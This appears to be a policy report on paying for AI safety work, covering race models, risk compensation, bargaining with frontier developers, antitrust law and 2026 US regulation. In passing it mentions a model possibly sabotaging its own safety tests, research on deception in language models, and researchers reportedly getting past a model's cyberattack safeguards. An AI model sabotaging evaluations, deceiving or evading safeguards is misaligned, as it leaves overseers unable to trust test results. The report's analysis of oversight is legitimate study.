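When the developers are identical, cheaper computing makes them safer only if θ is below α/β. A developer that doubles both kinds of computing multiplies its odds of safety by 2^(α − θβ). If α and β are both 0.5, the odds rise by 41% when θ is 0 and fall by 29% when θ is 2. Nobody knows the value of θ for frontier systems. Jensen and colleagues cite 2022 evidence that helpful models and harmless ones improve at similar rates as they grow, but that is weak evidence about today's systems.

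### A worked case with two developers

Suppose α and β are 0.5, θ is 2, A is 5 and B is 1. The prize is worth $1 billion and a disaster costs each developer half of that, so d is 0.5. Computing is measured in units that cost $1 billion each, so r is 1 and 0.05 units cost $50 million. The safety formula becomes s = 5√Xs/Xp.

Each developer buys computing until another dollar of it adds only a dollar to its expected payoff. The two are identical, so q is ½, and differentiating the payoff gives

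r·Xs = σ / (2(1 + s))

r·Xp = σ(1/8 − 1/(1 + s))

In the second equation, 1/8 is the gain from a better chance of winning, and 1/(1 + s) is the loss from a better-performing system being less safe.

These equations can be solved by trial and error. If s is 15, then σ is (15/16)² = 0.879, Xs is 0.0275 and Xp is 0.0549. Putting these values back into the safety formula gives s = 15.1, very close to the initial guess. The exact answer is 15.03, at which each developer spends $27 million on safety and $55 million on performance, and the chance of a disaster is 12.1%.

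Now suppose a government pays half the price of all computing, so r is 0.5. The same method gives s = 13.15. Each developer uses $61 million of computing for safety and $94 million for performance, measured at the old price. Safety computing has more than doubled, which alone would raise the odds of safety by about 50%. But performance computing has risen by 71%, which divides the odds by 1.71. The chance of a disaster rises to 13.6%, and the government has spent $155 million.

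| Payment | Cost to the payer | Chance of a disaster |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 12.1% |
| Half the price of all computing, both developers | $155m | 13.6% |
| Half the price of safety computing only, both developers | $49m | 10.6% |
| Half the price of all computing, one developer | $76m | 12.7% |
| 90% of the price of all computing, one developer | $529m | 12.8% |
| 99% of the price of all computing, one developer | $3.9bn | 11.0% |
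| A published finding that doubles A for both developers | cost of the research | 9.1% |

A discount that applies only to safety computing reduces the risk, but the competing developers also buy 15% more computing for performance, because extra performance does less damage when a system is safer. Without that increase, the risk would have fallen to 9.3%, so the extra performance cancels nearly half of the gain.

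The safety-only discount also depends on good auditing. If developers relabel all their performance work as safety work, the risk rises to 13.6%. Giving each developer, say, $20 million of safety computing would have no effect, because both already buy more than that and would cut their own purchases by the same amount.

### Which developer to favour

Subsidising only one developer also raises the risk in the example, unless the subsidy is enormous. With half-price computing, the favoured developer builds a better-performing but less safe system, and its rival becomes slightly less safe too. Jensen and colleagues found that a large enough subsidy to one developer can make a disaster as unlikely as the payer wants, because the others can hardly compete and the favoured one can concentrate on safety. But in the example the payer spends $3.9 billion, nearly four times the value of the prize,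 to reduce the risk from 12.1% to 11.0%. The result also assumes that developers want performance only in order to win, and the model leaves out the danger of giving one company so much power.

Jensen and colleagues also considered smaller subsidies for developers of unequal strength. If any developer can cause a disaster, whom to help depends on θ. When θ is low, both developers are willing to invest in safety, but helping the stronger one widens the gap and pushes the weaker one to cut corners, so it is safer to help the weaker one. When θ is high, closing the gap makes both cut corners, so it is better to help the stronger one. At the highest values of θ they show, it is best to help neither.

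If only the winner can cause a disaster, helping the stronger developer is better for any θ above −1. That range includes every case where higher performance makes safety harder. A payer therefore has to judge whether the main danger comes from the leading system or from a careless attempt to catch up.

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) provides some evidence that people who fall behind take more risk. It had participants choose between safe and unsafe development in a simulated race. Companies have lawyers, investors and reputations, so they may behave differently from individuals in a game, but the result fits the worry about widening the gap between developers.

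The models give only weak support for favouring the more cautious developer. In one version, the cautious developer is the one that believes a low risk takes a lot of spending. It is safer to subsidise that developer if only the winner can cause a disaster and the developers' beliefs differ enough. It may not be safer if their beliefs differ only moderately, or if any developer can cause a disaster.

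In another version, the cautious developer has more to lose in a disaster, and it is often safer to subsidise its less cautious rival. The careless developer will sacrifice much more safety to keep up, so subsidising it takes some pressure off it, while subsidising the cautious one adds to that pressure. *Subsidies/taxes for safety-conscious actors*, from a series of posts by Jensen, reports cases where this holds even if the cautious developer is also better at safety research. Jensen was not certain what drives the result but suspected that it depends on assuming any developer can cause a disaster, even one that loses the competition. A good safety record is probably not enough reason to give a company general support.

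### How the number of rivals changes the answer

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) studies a race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that can do a wide range of mental work at or above the human level. Each firm divides limited resources between speed, which improves its chance of being first, and safety, which lowers the chance of catastrophe but delays AGI. When the same total resources are spread over more firms, a larger share goes into speed and the risk of catastrophe rises.

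In the model, a firm can expect to gain from somebody building AGI only if the number of firms is below a critical level. Above that level, every firm expects to lose but races anyway. Suppose AGI brings the winner a prize worth 100 and carries a 20% chance of a catastrophe that costs every firm 100. With two equal firms, each expects 0.8 × 50 − 20 = 20. With ten, each expects 0.8 × 10 − 20 = −12. The expected payoff reaches zero at four firms, which is the critical number in this example. Each of the ten firms still races because quitting would leave it with nearly the same chance of catastrophe and no chance at the prize, for an expected payoff of about −20.

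The effect of a subsidy depends on whether the industry has more or fewer firms than that number. Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner. With few firms it can also make AGI safer, because they spend some of those resources on safety, but with many firms it makes AGI more dangerous. Limits on computing power can therefore backfire when there are few firms. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that mergers, limits on resources and a cautious public project can each help in some circumstances. In an interview with the Harris School of Public Policy (2026), Dziuda suggested limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain. A public project that puts safety ahead of speed could also lead private developers to be more careful.

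The advice depends on the model, though. *Competitively Irresponsible* (Polborn, 2025) earlier analysed a contest in which danger arises once there are two competitors, but adding more makes everyone less reckless. The levels of risk that can last depend only on the most reckless player, so a payer who made a fairly cautious developer more cautious would change nothing. Competition can also push firms towards safety for ordinary commercial reasons, as it does in Tsoy's analysis when they compete for business customers. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' set-up looks closer to the present industry, but a payer should be wary of supporting a merger based on one model.

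### When safer methods lead to more dangerous systems

In the worked case, developers responded to cheaper safety by building more capable systems. This is called *risk compensation*, and the standard example is drivers who go faster in safer cars. Unlike crowding out, it can happen even if the developer has no safety budget to cut.

Risk compensation can happen without a race. *Notes on risk compensation* describes a single developer that picks a level of capability C after outsiders have done an amount S of safety work. In a simple version, the chance of survival is e^(−C/S) and the developer's payoff is (C + 1) times that chance, where the 1 is the value of life without AI. The developer does best by choosing C = S − 1. The table caps C at 9.

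| Safety work (S) | Capability chosen (C) | Chance of survival |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 100% |
| 2 | 1 | 61% |
| 5 | 4 | 45% |
| 10 | 9 | 41% |
| 30 | 9 | 74% |
| 90 | 9 | 90% |

With very little safety work, the developer builds nothing and everyone survives. More safety work makes building worthwhile, so the chance of survival falls. That chance rises again only once the developer has reached the limit of what it wants or is able to build. Aeroplanes followed a similar path. Few people would have flown in one as dangerous as the first prototypes, so early safety work led more people to fly. Later safety work made each flight much safer, because passengers would gain almost nothing from flying recklessly.

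Competition tends to make the effect stronger. Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* describes a model in which rivalry can cancel the whole benefit of every company learning a cheaper way to align its systems. Companies that ignore safety are an exception in the model. They already build the most capable systems they can, so a safer method can't speed them up and its full benefit remains. A small improvement therefore does the most good among the least cautious developers. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) found the same pattern among rival states. Making the riskiest technologies safer can do less good than expected, or even harm, unless the states are already using them.

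### Does a lower safety tax still help?

The usual reply is that a lower safety tax lets a careful company stay careful without dropping out of the race. In the worked case, a published finding that doubles A cuts the risk from 12.1% to 9.1%. The developers respond by using 23% less computing for safety and 29% more for performance. If they had changed neither, the risk would have fallen to 6.3%. Crowding out and risk compensation together therefore cancel about half of the gain, but the remaining reduction is still large.

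*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) reaches a similar answer with a different model. Three developers choose what share of their computing to spend on making models more capable, and always spend 5% on safety. Gan assumes that racing at full speed carries a 75% chance of catastrophe, a figure from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. When each month of safety research yields 25% more knowledge, the risk would fall to 63% if the developers kept their old pace. But a month of delay then prevents less harm, so they raise the share they spend on capabilities from 50% to 61%, and the risk falls only to 66%. For larger improvements too, the faster race cancels 26% to 34% of the reduction in risk.

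Gan also calculated that if every developer had to put 25% of its computing into safety, the risk would fall to 54%, with developers using all the rest for capabilities research. If a common rule also limited that research, the risk would be about 4%. The exact figures depend on the assumptions, but the gap suggests that paying for safety can't replace restraint on speed. If only one developer slows to the pace of the common rule, the risk falls only to 57%, because its rivals cut their research share just from 50% to 35%.

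The reply is probably right in most cases. Complete cancellation happens only under special conditions, such as when companies are far from the limit of what they can build and gain a lot from each further step. Unfortunately, that may describe frontier developers fairly well now.

A developer may also overestimate how well a new method works and take more risk than it meant to. A payer that funds a safety method should therefore also fund an independent test and publish the result.

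### What to find out before paying

A payer should first find out whether the recipient is a competing developer that could use the payment to go faster. A university or nonprofit that receives computing power for safety research can't use it to beat a rival to market. Its published findings may still lead developers to take more risk, but this cancels only part of the benefit in both models. A frontier developer, however, can use general computing credits, or staff hired with a grant, to build its next model. *Compute pricing and the AI safety tax*, Jensen's summary of the joint paper, concludes that changing prices alone isn't especially promising, and that subsidies tied to conduct, such as a discount for developers that pass a safety audit, are probably much better.

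If the money has to go to a frontier developer, the payer needs to know how the others will respond. An offer open to every developer on the same terms doesn't widen the gap between them, and requiring the recipient to publish its results helps the others too. Gan finds that if developers published all their capability findings immediately, nobody could get ahead, and they would slow to the pace they would choose together. In practice, publication is late and incomplete and also reaches foreign rivals, so requiring developers to publish safety findings is safer than relying on openness to slow the race.

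Tools for checking on rivals can also help in these models. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) studied two firms that each decide when to stop developing a technology that could destroy them both. Both eventually stop if each can learn quickly enough that the other has stopped; otherwise, both may race until disaster strikes. Faster checking can also tempt a firm to wait for its rival to stop first, so better tools don't always help. Still, these results are a good reason to pay for verification equipment, which no developer can use to improve its own models.

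It is harder to judge whether paying for better testing before release will backfire. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) models two firms that can either release a system now or test it first. The firm that releases first wins a larger share of the market, which can lead both to release too early. But each can also learn from the other's release, so both may wait longer than is best for them jointly. More accurate tests can make a rush to release either more or less likely. A payer could reduce this uncertainty by offering rival developers the same terms and making part of the payment depend on finishing the tests before release.

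## Buying from a handful of companies

For some safety work, the only possible sellers are the frontier developers. Fatima Khan, of the Institute for Security and Technology, counts roughly five of them in the United States debate (*Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, 2026). If the payer's question is about one company's unreleased model, that company is the only seller.

### Work that needs the developer

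*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) sorts outside access into levels. With black-box access, a researcher sends prompts and reads the answers. White-box access adds the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) and its activations (the values it computes as it runs). Grey-box access falls between the two. "Outside-the-box" access is a separate kind that covers source code, training data and the company's own test results.

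Anyone can have white-box access to a downloadable model. Sebastian Raschka calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) that the best of these, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best closed models on sale in early December 2026, and that the best American one was about six months behind. In October Epoch AI put the lag in cybersecurity at six to seven months. So a researcher who wants to know how deception arises in language models generally can study a downloadable model that is only a few months behind. A defence ministry that won't run Chinese software would have to use one about six months behind. Work on verification devices, software repairs and most theory doesn't require a developer's help.

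Waiting doesn't help answer questions about a particular company, such as whether its next model would sabotage its own safety tests, or what went wrong in an accident. Answering them requires access to unreleased models, training records and sometimes a version of the model without its safeguards. The largest experiments also require more chips than most outsiders can rent.

Developers currently decide who gets access to their models, and according to *Frontier AI Auditing* they often allow only black-box access. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) gives one good reason for caution, warning that someone with deep access may be able to reconstruct parts of a model, possibly even its weights. It also says that testing on the company's own servers or premises reduces this risk, because the weights never leave. Security therefore mostly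 affects how a company should give access and what that costs.

### What a single seller can charge

Suppose a payer values access to an unreleased model at $50 million, and providing it costs the company $5 million. The deal creates a gain of $45 million. If the two sides split that gain evenly, the price is $27.5 million, more than five times the company's cost.

Now suppose the payer could study a downloadable model instead. The results would be worth $40 million and the study would cost $12 million, so this alternative has a net value of $28 million. A deal with the company now adds only $17 million to what the payer could get anyway. Half of that is $8.5 million, and the price falls to $13.5 million. With an even split, the general formula is

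price = (v + c − o) / 2

where v is the value of access to the payer, c is the company's cost and o is the net value of the payer's best alternative.

The payer saves $14 million even if it never carries out the other study, so it could spend up to that amount beforehand to make the study possible.

That is probably optimistic. Under another theory of bargaining, an alternative matters only if the payer would otherwise walk away. The payer gained $22.5 million in the first deal, so an alternative worth $20 million would not lower the price. With an alternative worth $28 million, the company would have to leave the payer at least that much, so the price would fall only to $22 million. Ken Binmore, Avner Shaked and John Sutton compared the two theories in *An Outside Option Experiment* (1989), and the second fit the results better. A weak substitute may therefore not help in a negotiation,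 so a payer should fund one that it would really use.

The payer also doesn't know that access costs the company $5 million in staff and computing. The company may also fear the findings. A 5% chance of losing $400 million in profit after a critical report adds $20 million to its expected cost, for a total of $25 million. If the payer has no alternative, splitting the gains evenly then gives a price of $37.5 million. A company with nothing to fear can claim the same cost and collect an extra $10 million. A good alternative limits how much a company can exaggerate, because when the alternative is worth $28 million, no deal makes sense if the company's cost is above $22 million. A public payer should probably not compensate companies for the risk of bad publicity, since that would pay more to companies with more damaging information to hide.

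### Few sellers and each form of payment

An auction can reveal costs, but only with enough bidders. Suppose each company's cost is equally likely to be anywhere between $5 million and $25 million, and the lowest bidder wins and is paid the second-lowest bid. The average price is $8.6 million with ten bidders, $11.7 million with five and $18.3 million with two. Five companies are enough for a tolerable auction for a general experiment on large models, but an auction isn't possible for access to one company's model, because only that company can sell it.

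Milestone payments are vulnerable to the collusion that Rehse and colleagues worry about, because three companies can agree on what reward to demand much more easily than thirty can. A payer can protect itself by deciding what the result is worth before asking any company its price, and never paying more than that.

If only one company can supply something, an advance market commitment for it is just an offer of a price, and the company can hold out for a better one. With a grant, the payer can't easily tell whether the company has charged its ordinary costs to the project. Tax credits are least affected by having few suppliers, because the law sets one rate for everyone and nobody bargains.

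### Budgets and payments

Anthropic's operating expenses were $12.65 billion in 2025, including $7.33 billion for computing and infrastructure, according to Reuters' *Anthropic's IPO filings*. Alphabet, Google's parent company, expects to spend $195 billion to $205 billion on capital investment in 2026 (TheWrap's *YouTube Ad Revenue Jumps 9% in Third Quarter*). That total includes data centres for its other businesses. The table compares these figures with some of the largest safety payments and the invented contract for less cheating.

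| Payment | Amount | Share of Anthropic's 2025 operating expenses | Time Alphabet takes to invest as much |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contract for less cheating (example) | $20m | 0.2% | 53 minutes |
| Nvidia's pledge to British researchers, per year | $50m | 0.4% | 2 hours |
| Coefficient Giving's grant to Resolution | $160m | 1.3% | 7 hours |
| All alignment research worldwide, per year (Fox's upper estimate) | $400m | 3.2% | 18 hours |

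None of the real payments in the table goes to a frontier developer as a reward for safety work, so a payer that wanted to buy from one would have almost no precedent to follow. Anthropic has also grown since 2025. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a reading of the company's share prospectus, says that it has $131 billion on hand and has committed to roughly $800 billion of computing over the coming years. At 4% interest, the cash would earn $20 million in under a day and a half.

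A company can still accept a small contract that pays more than the job costs, but the job may lack something other than money. A research director who is short of chips, as the leaders of OpenAI's Superalignment team were, gains nothing from $20 million in the company's general account. The size of the payment matters even more when the payer wants something that slows the company down. Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic will accept outside evaluators on its own, but will not slow its development unless the whole industry does, and that it expects to lose to its rivals if it fails to automate AI research. Foundations and governments seem able to afford access, but they probably can't afford to buy a delay.

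### Ways to get a better deal

The bargaining example supports funding outside substitutes, such as a well-equipped laboratory that works on downloadable models. The laboratory produces research even if negotiations with the company fail. However, better downloadable models also help people who want to misuse them, and the laboratory's research can't show what is happening inside a closed company.

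*Payment in kind* means offering something that costs the payer less than it is worth to the company. Governments have experts on chemical and biological weapons, and classified intelligence about who is trying to steal models. If a briefing costs a government $2 million to prepare and is worth $20 million to a developer, it can replace most of a cash payment. Khan cautions that the clearances and data-sharing arrangements needed to use such assets in model evaluation don't yet exist in usable form. Chips are the other obvious payment, but a developer racing its competitors may use them to go faster.

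An *open-book contract* lets the payer inspect the company's costs and adds an agreed margin. If access costs the company $5 million and the margin is 20%, the payer would pay $6 million. But a company that earns a percentage of its costs has no reason to keep them down, and it has to decide how much of its shared costs to charge to the payer. If a safety experiment uses chips that would otherwise have served customers, the company could count the cost as the electricity, the rental price or the lost sales, and the lost sales may be many times the cost of the electricity. The contract should set one price per chip-hour in advance.

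The payer can also require publication, as in the first American tax credit proposal. The company will ask for more money, or agree and then delay. The payer can help prevent delays by setting a deadline for the company's security review and holding back part of the payment until the report is published.

Pooled buying helps governments less against a powerful seller than it seems. Suppose three governments each value access at $50 million, and giving access to all three costs the company $5 million in total. If they bargain together, an even split of the gains gives a price of $77.5 million. If they bargain one after another, the first pays $27.5 million and the others $25 million each, for the same total. Pooling helps more when the governments share the cost of an alternative. Suppose a laboratory costs $30 million to set up and lowers each government's price by $14 million. No government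 would build it for its own savings alone, but together they save $42 million. They would then have to agree on what to study and who may see the results, which could easily take longer than the three-month gap between closed and downloadable models.

A government that licensed AI development could demand access instead of buying it, but most have no such licence.

### Joint research and antitrust law

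The companies could also do the research together. Felstead (2026), in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, suggests that fear of regulators may have kept unreleased models out of the tests that OpenAI and Anthropic ran on each other's models in 2025.

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American law on agreements between competitors, forbids agreements in restraint of trade. Courts treat some agreements, including those to fix prices, rig bids or limit output, as illegal *per se*, whatever their justification. They judge most others under the *rule of reason*, weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. An agreement between companies on how large a safety reward to demand would be illegal *per se*.

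Holland & Knight's guide *AI Pacing Agreements* contrasts a promise to slow capabilities together with a promise to invest in safety research together while each company sets its own timetable. A court could treat the first as a limit on output. The joint investment is much safer. Under the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, the rule of reason applies automatically to joint experiments, testing and exchanges of research information. If the companies notify the authorities within 90 days of signing, and the Justice Department publishes the notice, they also limit what they can owe to the actual damage, according to the department's *Filing a Notification Under the NCRPA*. Otherwise a successful plaintiff can collect three times as much, so a $100 million loss would cost the companies $300 million. Felstead notes that the act does not cover agreements to restrict output.

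On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay urging the industry to slow down, and the heads of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind publicly agreed the same day. Six days later four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini filed an antitrust suit against the companies in a federal court in California, on behalf of all paying subscribers. They argued that the slowdown would make subscriptions less valuable (Huamani, 2026, in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). In November the judge refused to let SpaceXAI separate itself from the case (Mathur-Ashton, 2026, in *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action*).

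The plaintiffs still have to show that there was an agreement, and public statements of support may not amount to one. Their complaint is about slowing down, so it threatens a jointly funded safety laboratory only indirectly. It might still frighten company lawyers away from both slowing down and funding a joint laboratory.

Amodei had asked for a "narrow waiver" for certain safety conversations. OpenAI's Sam Altman replied that the companies need not wait for an exemption. Current and former officials mostly think one is unnecessary. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, said that regulation plus an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging", meaning it would protect the leading companies from new rivals. Stanley Woodward, who runs the Justice Department's antitrust division, offered to meet with any laboratory that had a concrete concern (Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration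 And Antitrust*). *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the industry's request a ruse.

Felstead is more sympathetic and would have Congress extend the research act to time-limited pauses that respond to a specific danger and are subject to review. In the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), most of the antitrust experts on a panel opposed a formal exemption but wanted guidance. One pointed to the long history of industries setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Another thought a Supreme Court decision about engineers arguably bars agencies from accepting any loss of competition in exchange for safety.

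Companies have little guidance at the moment because the agencies withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration in December 2024 and were rewriting them as of July 2026 (U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt*, 2026). Companies can ask the Justice Department to review a specific plan beforehand. For a payer who only wants shared research, that review and the notification are probably enough. The project should exchange technical findings but not prices, release dates or training plans. A payer who wants the companies to slow down together needs a government to order it.

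Joint research has drawbacks even when it is legal. The companies choose the questions, and they have little reason to choose ones that could embarrass them. A payer who funds a single joint body also gives up the chance to make the companies compete with each other.

### Research that depends on the company

A researcher can depend on a company for a salary, model credits or permission to study its models, and each gives the company some influence over the result. The best evidence on the influence of funding comes from medicine. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh et al., 2017) reviewed comparisons of drug and device studies with and without industry funding. The industry-funded studies were 27% more likely to report favourable results and 34% more likely to reach favourable conclusions. They did about as well on standard quality checks, so the bias probably came from choices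 such as what to compare the drug with and which results to publish. A payer therefore can't rely on reading the finished paper carefully to find such bias.

For AI there are individual cases but apparently no comparable statistics. OpenAI funded FrontierMath, a difficult mathematics test built by Epoch AI. Epoch's contract kept it from disclosing the funding until about the time OpenAI announced a record score in December 2024, and some of the mathematicians who wrote problems had not known about it. OpenAI also had access to many of the problems and solutions. Nobody has shown that this inflated the score, but readers could not take into account a connection they didn't know about.

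Evaluators who work inside companies raise the same question on a larger scale. *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel*, a hostile opinion piece in The American Conservative, says that Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture $1 billion over five years to act as an evaluator. That would be $200 million a year, half of Fox's estimate for all alignment research. A firm with that much to lose has a strong reason to stay on good terms with its client, however honest its staff are. The article also objects that METR, an evaluator that takes no money from AI companies, has had funding from a foundation whose co-founder now works at Anthropic. That tie is worth knowing about, but it is much weaker than a direct payment.

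Replacing the company's money helps, at least in one case where researchers have tried it. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories used to choose and pay the auditors who measured their pollution. Esther Duflo and colleagues ran a two-year experiment with 473 plants, described in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013). For about half the plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central pool and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the standard, and the plants then polluted less. The researchers changed several things at once, and in the second year they also paid auditors for accuracy, so the experiment can't show how much the source of the money mattered by itself.

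A similar pool for AI would be easy to organise because there are about five developers. The companies could pay into it, and a public body would choose the evaluators. Khan suggests a government-run assessor could be faster and more independent than a new private industry, though the government lacks the model access, methods and specialists.

Researchers would still need the companies' permission under the pool. A company that dislikes a report can decline to renew access or credits, and a researcher who expects this may soften the report. The payer should buy access for a fixed term of several years, with a right to publish, and require the company to repay the money if it withdraws access early for any reason other than a security breach.

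## Incentives where no licence is needed to build or release AI

A government that can refuse permission can get safety work done without paying for it from its own budget. An *operating licence* is permission that a company needs to build or sell something, and a company will do a lot to keep it. Suppose a month's delay to a new model would cost a developer $100 million in profit. If the government would otherwise hold the model back for that month, the developer will do $60 million of safety research to release it on time. Customers will bear some of that cost through higher prices.

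Medicine is the usual example of approval regulation. In *Approval Regulation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Carpenter (2024) describes how the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) combines two powers. It requires a company to run experiments on a new drug, and it can then veto the sale based on the results. Companies run more trials than they otherwise would because the FDA demands more evidence than most of them would. They also have a reason to behave well for decades, since their newest drugs earn the most and each one needs the same agency's approval.

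### Exclusivity and vouchers for neglected diseases

Because the FDA can refuse approval, it can also reward companies. Besides the tax credit for orphan drugs, the 1983 act gave the first company to win approval of a drug for a rare disease seven years of exclusivity. During that time the FDA will not normally approve the same drug from anyone else for that disease.

Suppose a drug costs $400 million to develop and then earns $100 million a year. At a 10% discount rate, seven years of those earnings are worth $487 million, so the project is worthwhile. If a copy arrived after two years and took away all the profit, the earnings would be worth only $174 million and nobody would start. Patients and their insurers pay for these earnings through the drug's price.

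Exclusivity doesn't help when the patients are too poor to pay. In 2007 Congress created the priority review voucher for drugs against tropical diseases. A company that wins approval for such a drug gets a voucher for a faster review of any other drug, with a target of six months instead of ten, and can use the voucher or sell it. If a drug will earn $50 million a month until its patent expires on a fixed date, reaching the market four months earlier is worth $200 million. Congress added vouchers for rare childhood diseases in 2012, and from 2016 to 2023 it also offered them for treatments against biological, chemical and nuclear attack.

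Congress's auditor, GAO, counted 31 vouchers awarded by September 2019. Companies had sold 17 of them, for $67 million to $350 million each. By early 2025 the price was around $150 million.

The evidence that vouchers brought new drugs is weak. GAO reported in 2020 that the few studies of the question had found little or no effect. All seven companies it interviewed said vouchers had influenced their decisions, but only one called them pivotal, and companies that receive vouchers have a reason to praise them. *Impact of the Priority Review Voucher Program on Drug Development for Rare Pediatric Diseases* (Hwang, Bourgeois and colleagues, 2019) found no increase in the number of new drugs entering trials, though more of the drugs already in trials moved on to the second phase. The first tropical disease voucher went to Novartis for a malaria drug that it had already sold abroad for years. If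 only one voucher in five leads to a drug that wouldn't otherwise exist, each extra drug costs $750 million in vouchers at the 2025 price.

Congress designed the childhood voucher to avoid some flaws of the tropical one. Pink Sheet's *Another Chance to Make Priority Review Vouchers Work* points out that legislators still can't set the value of a faster review. That value depends on which drugs are waiting and how many vouchers are for sale.

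### Telephone service for customers who lose money

For much of the twentieth century, American regulators let AT&T run most of the telephone network with little competition. In return, they expected it to serve places where a line cost more than it earned, with profitable customers covering the losses. The numbers in the table are invented.

| Customers | Number | Monthly price | Monthly cost per customer | Monthly profit |
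|---|---|---|---|---|
| City | 900,000 | $25 | $20 | $4.5m |
| Countryside | 100,000 | $25 | $65 | −$4.0m |
| City, after a rival takes 300,000 | 600,000 | $25 | $20 | $3.0m |

The company makes $0.5 million a month while regulators keep rivals out. A rival with no duty to serve the countryside can charge city customers $22 and still make a profit. Once the rival has taken 300,000 of them, the old company loses $1 million a month and has to raise prices or neglect the countryside.

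Something similar happened when regulators and courts let competitors into the long-distance market, starting in the 1970s. The Telecommunications Act of 1996 replaced the hidden subsidy with an open one, the Universal Service Fund. Telephone companies pay a percentage of their interstate revenue into the fund, which pays out roughly $8 billion a year for rural lines, poorer households, schools and clinics.

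### Why these bargains need a gate

Suppose a government wanted to use the same methods to get a treaty-verification tool from an AI developer.

A government could reward a developer for neglected safety work with a voucher for faster review of its next commercial model. The voucher is worth the number of days it saves multiplied by the model's profit per day. If developers can release models whenever they like, the voucher saves no days, and nobody will buy it.

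The government could offer a developer seven years as the only seller of the tool. The FDA enforces exclusivity by declining to approve copies, but AI companies don't need approval to release a product, so the government would have to find infringers and sue them. Exclusivity would also be a poor reward for safety methods, because it would keep other developers from using them. A voucher doesn't have this drawback, since its value comes from a different product.

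A legislature could also require each developer to spend money on unprofitable safety work. It can do that without a licence, by fining companies that don't comply. But the authorities then have to discover and prove the failure, often after the model is in use, whereas a licence makes the company prove its case beforehand. If the duty covers only some developers, the others can undercut them, as the telephone rival did.

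### The law at the end of 2026

The American government has not formally created a licence. President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), told agencies to design a voluntary framework for models with advanced cyberattack and defence abilities. Developers could give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, which the government would help choose. The order says that nothing in the section on this framework authorises mandatory licensing or preclearance.

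Ten days later the Commerce Department used export controls to shut down Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. Amazon researchers had reportedly found a way past Fable 5's safeguards against use in cyberattacks. According to the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets for AI policy*, the department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own employees, reportedly with as little as 90 minutes' notice. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality, so it suspended the models for everyone. Anthropic said other models already on sale could do the same things. Access to Fable 5 returned after nineteen days.

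The order's legal basis was doubtful. The Harvard Law Review calls export-control law a strained fit and notes that in May 2025 the department had rescinded the rule that would have created a category for model weights. Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, said the order lacked standards and relied on contested technical facts.

On 26 June OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, at the government's request. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had cleared a general release. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that these steps together amount to a licence. The centre often criticises the administration, but its account of the events matches others. On 13 October its vice president for technology policy wrote in the law publication Lawfare that the government had still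 not published the framework, so outsiders didn't know which models it covered or whether it stopped developers from sharing models with other governments (Conner, 2026, *The Many Open Questions*).

In September the president and six AI companies signed an accord, also voluntary, on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). California and New York require developers to publish safety frameworks, but developers don't need either state's approval to release a model.

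The European Union's AI Act also imposes duties without requiring a licence. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must test the models, protect them from theft, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. The European Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover and order it to withdraw a model. Enforcement depends on the Commission finding out what happened. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* says that OpenAI did not report a May 2026 incident involving RubyGems, a software repository, and suggests that uncertainty about the scope of the reporting duty may be one reason.

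Several people have proposed rules that could stop a release. In his June essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compared AI models to airliners and proposed that outside testers examine models above a computing threshold for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that makes the other three worse. The government could block or reverse the release of a model that failed. Quartz (2026) reports that fines under the plan would rise with repeated violations and depend on worldwide revenue. OpenAI had published its own plan eight days earlier, but Khan points out that the evaluator in OpenAI's plan could not block a release.

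In November, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposing that the government could also block training and that developers might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to build its successor. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* reports that some safety experts and legislators think even this is too weak. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban superintelligent AI. Congress has not passed any of these plans.

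### Is there anything to trade?

The government has already made one trade. When it lifted the June order, the Commerce Secretary said Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks proactively, coordinate on future models and report malicious activity. If the models earned $20 million a day, the shutdown cost the company $380 million, 19 times the hypothetical $20 million contract to reduce cheating. But it isn't clear how much new work the government got, because Anthropic already had an agreement with the same department on testing models before release, and the two sides negotiated the new terms privately.

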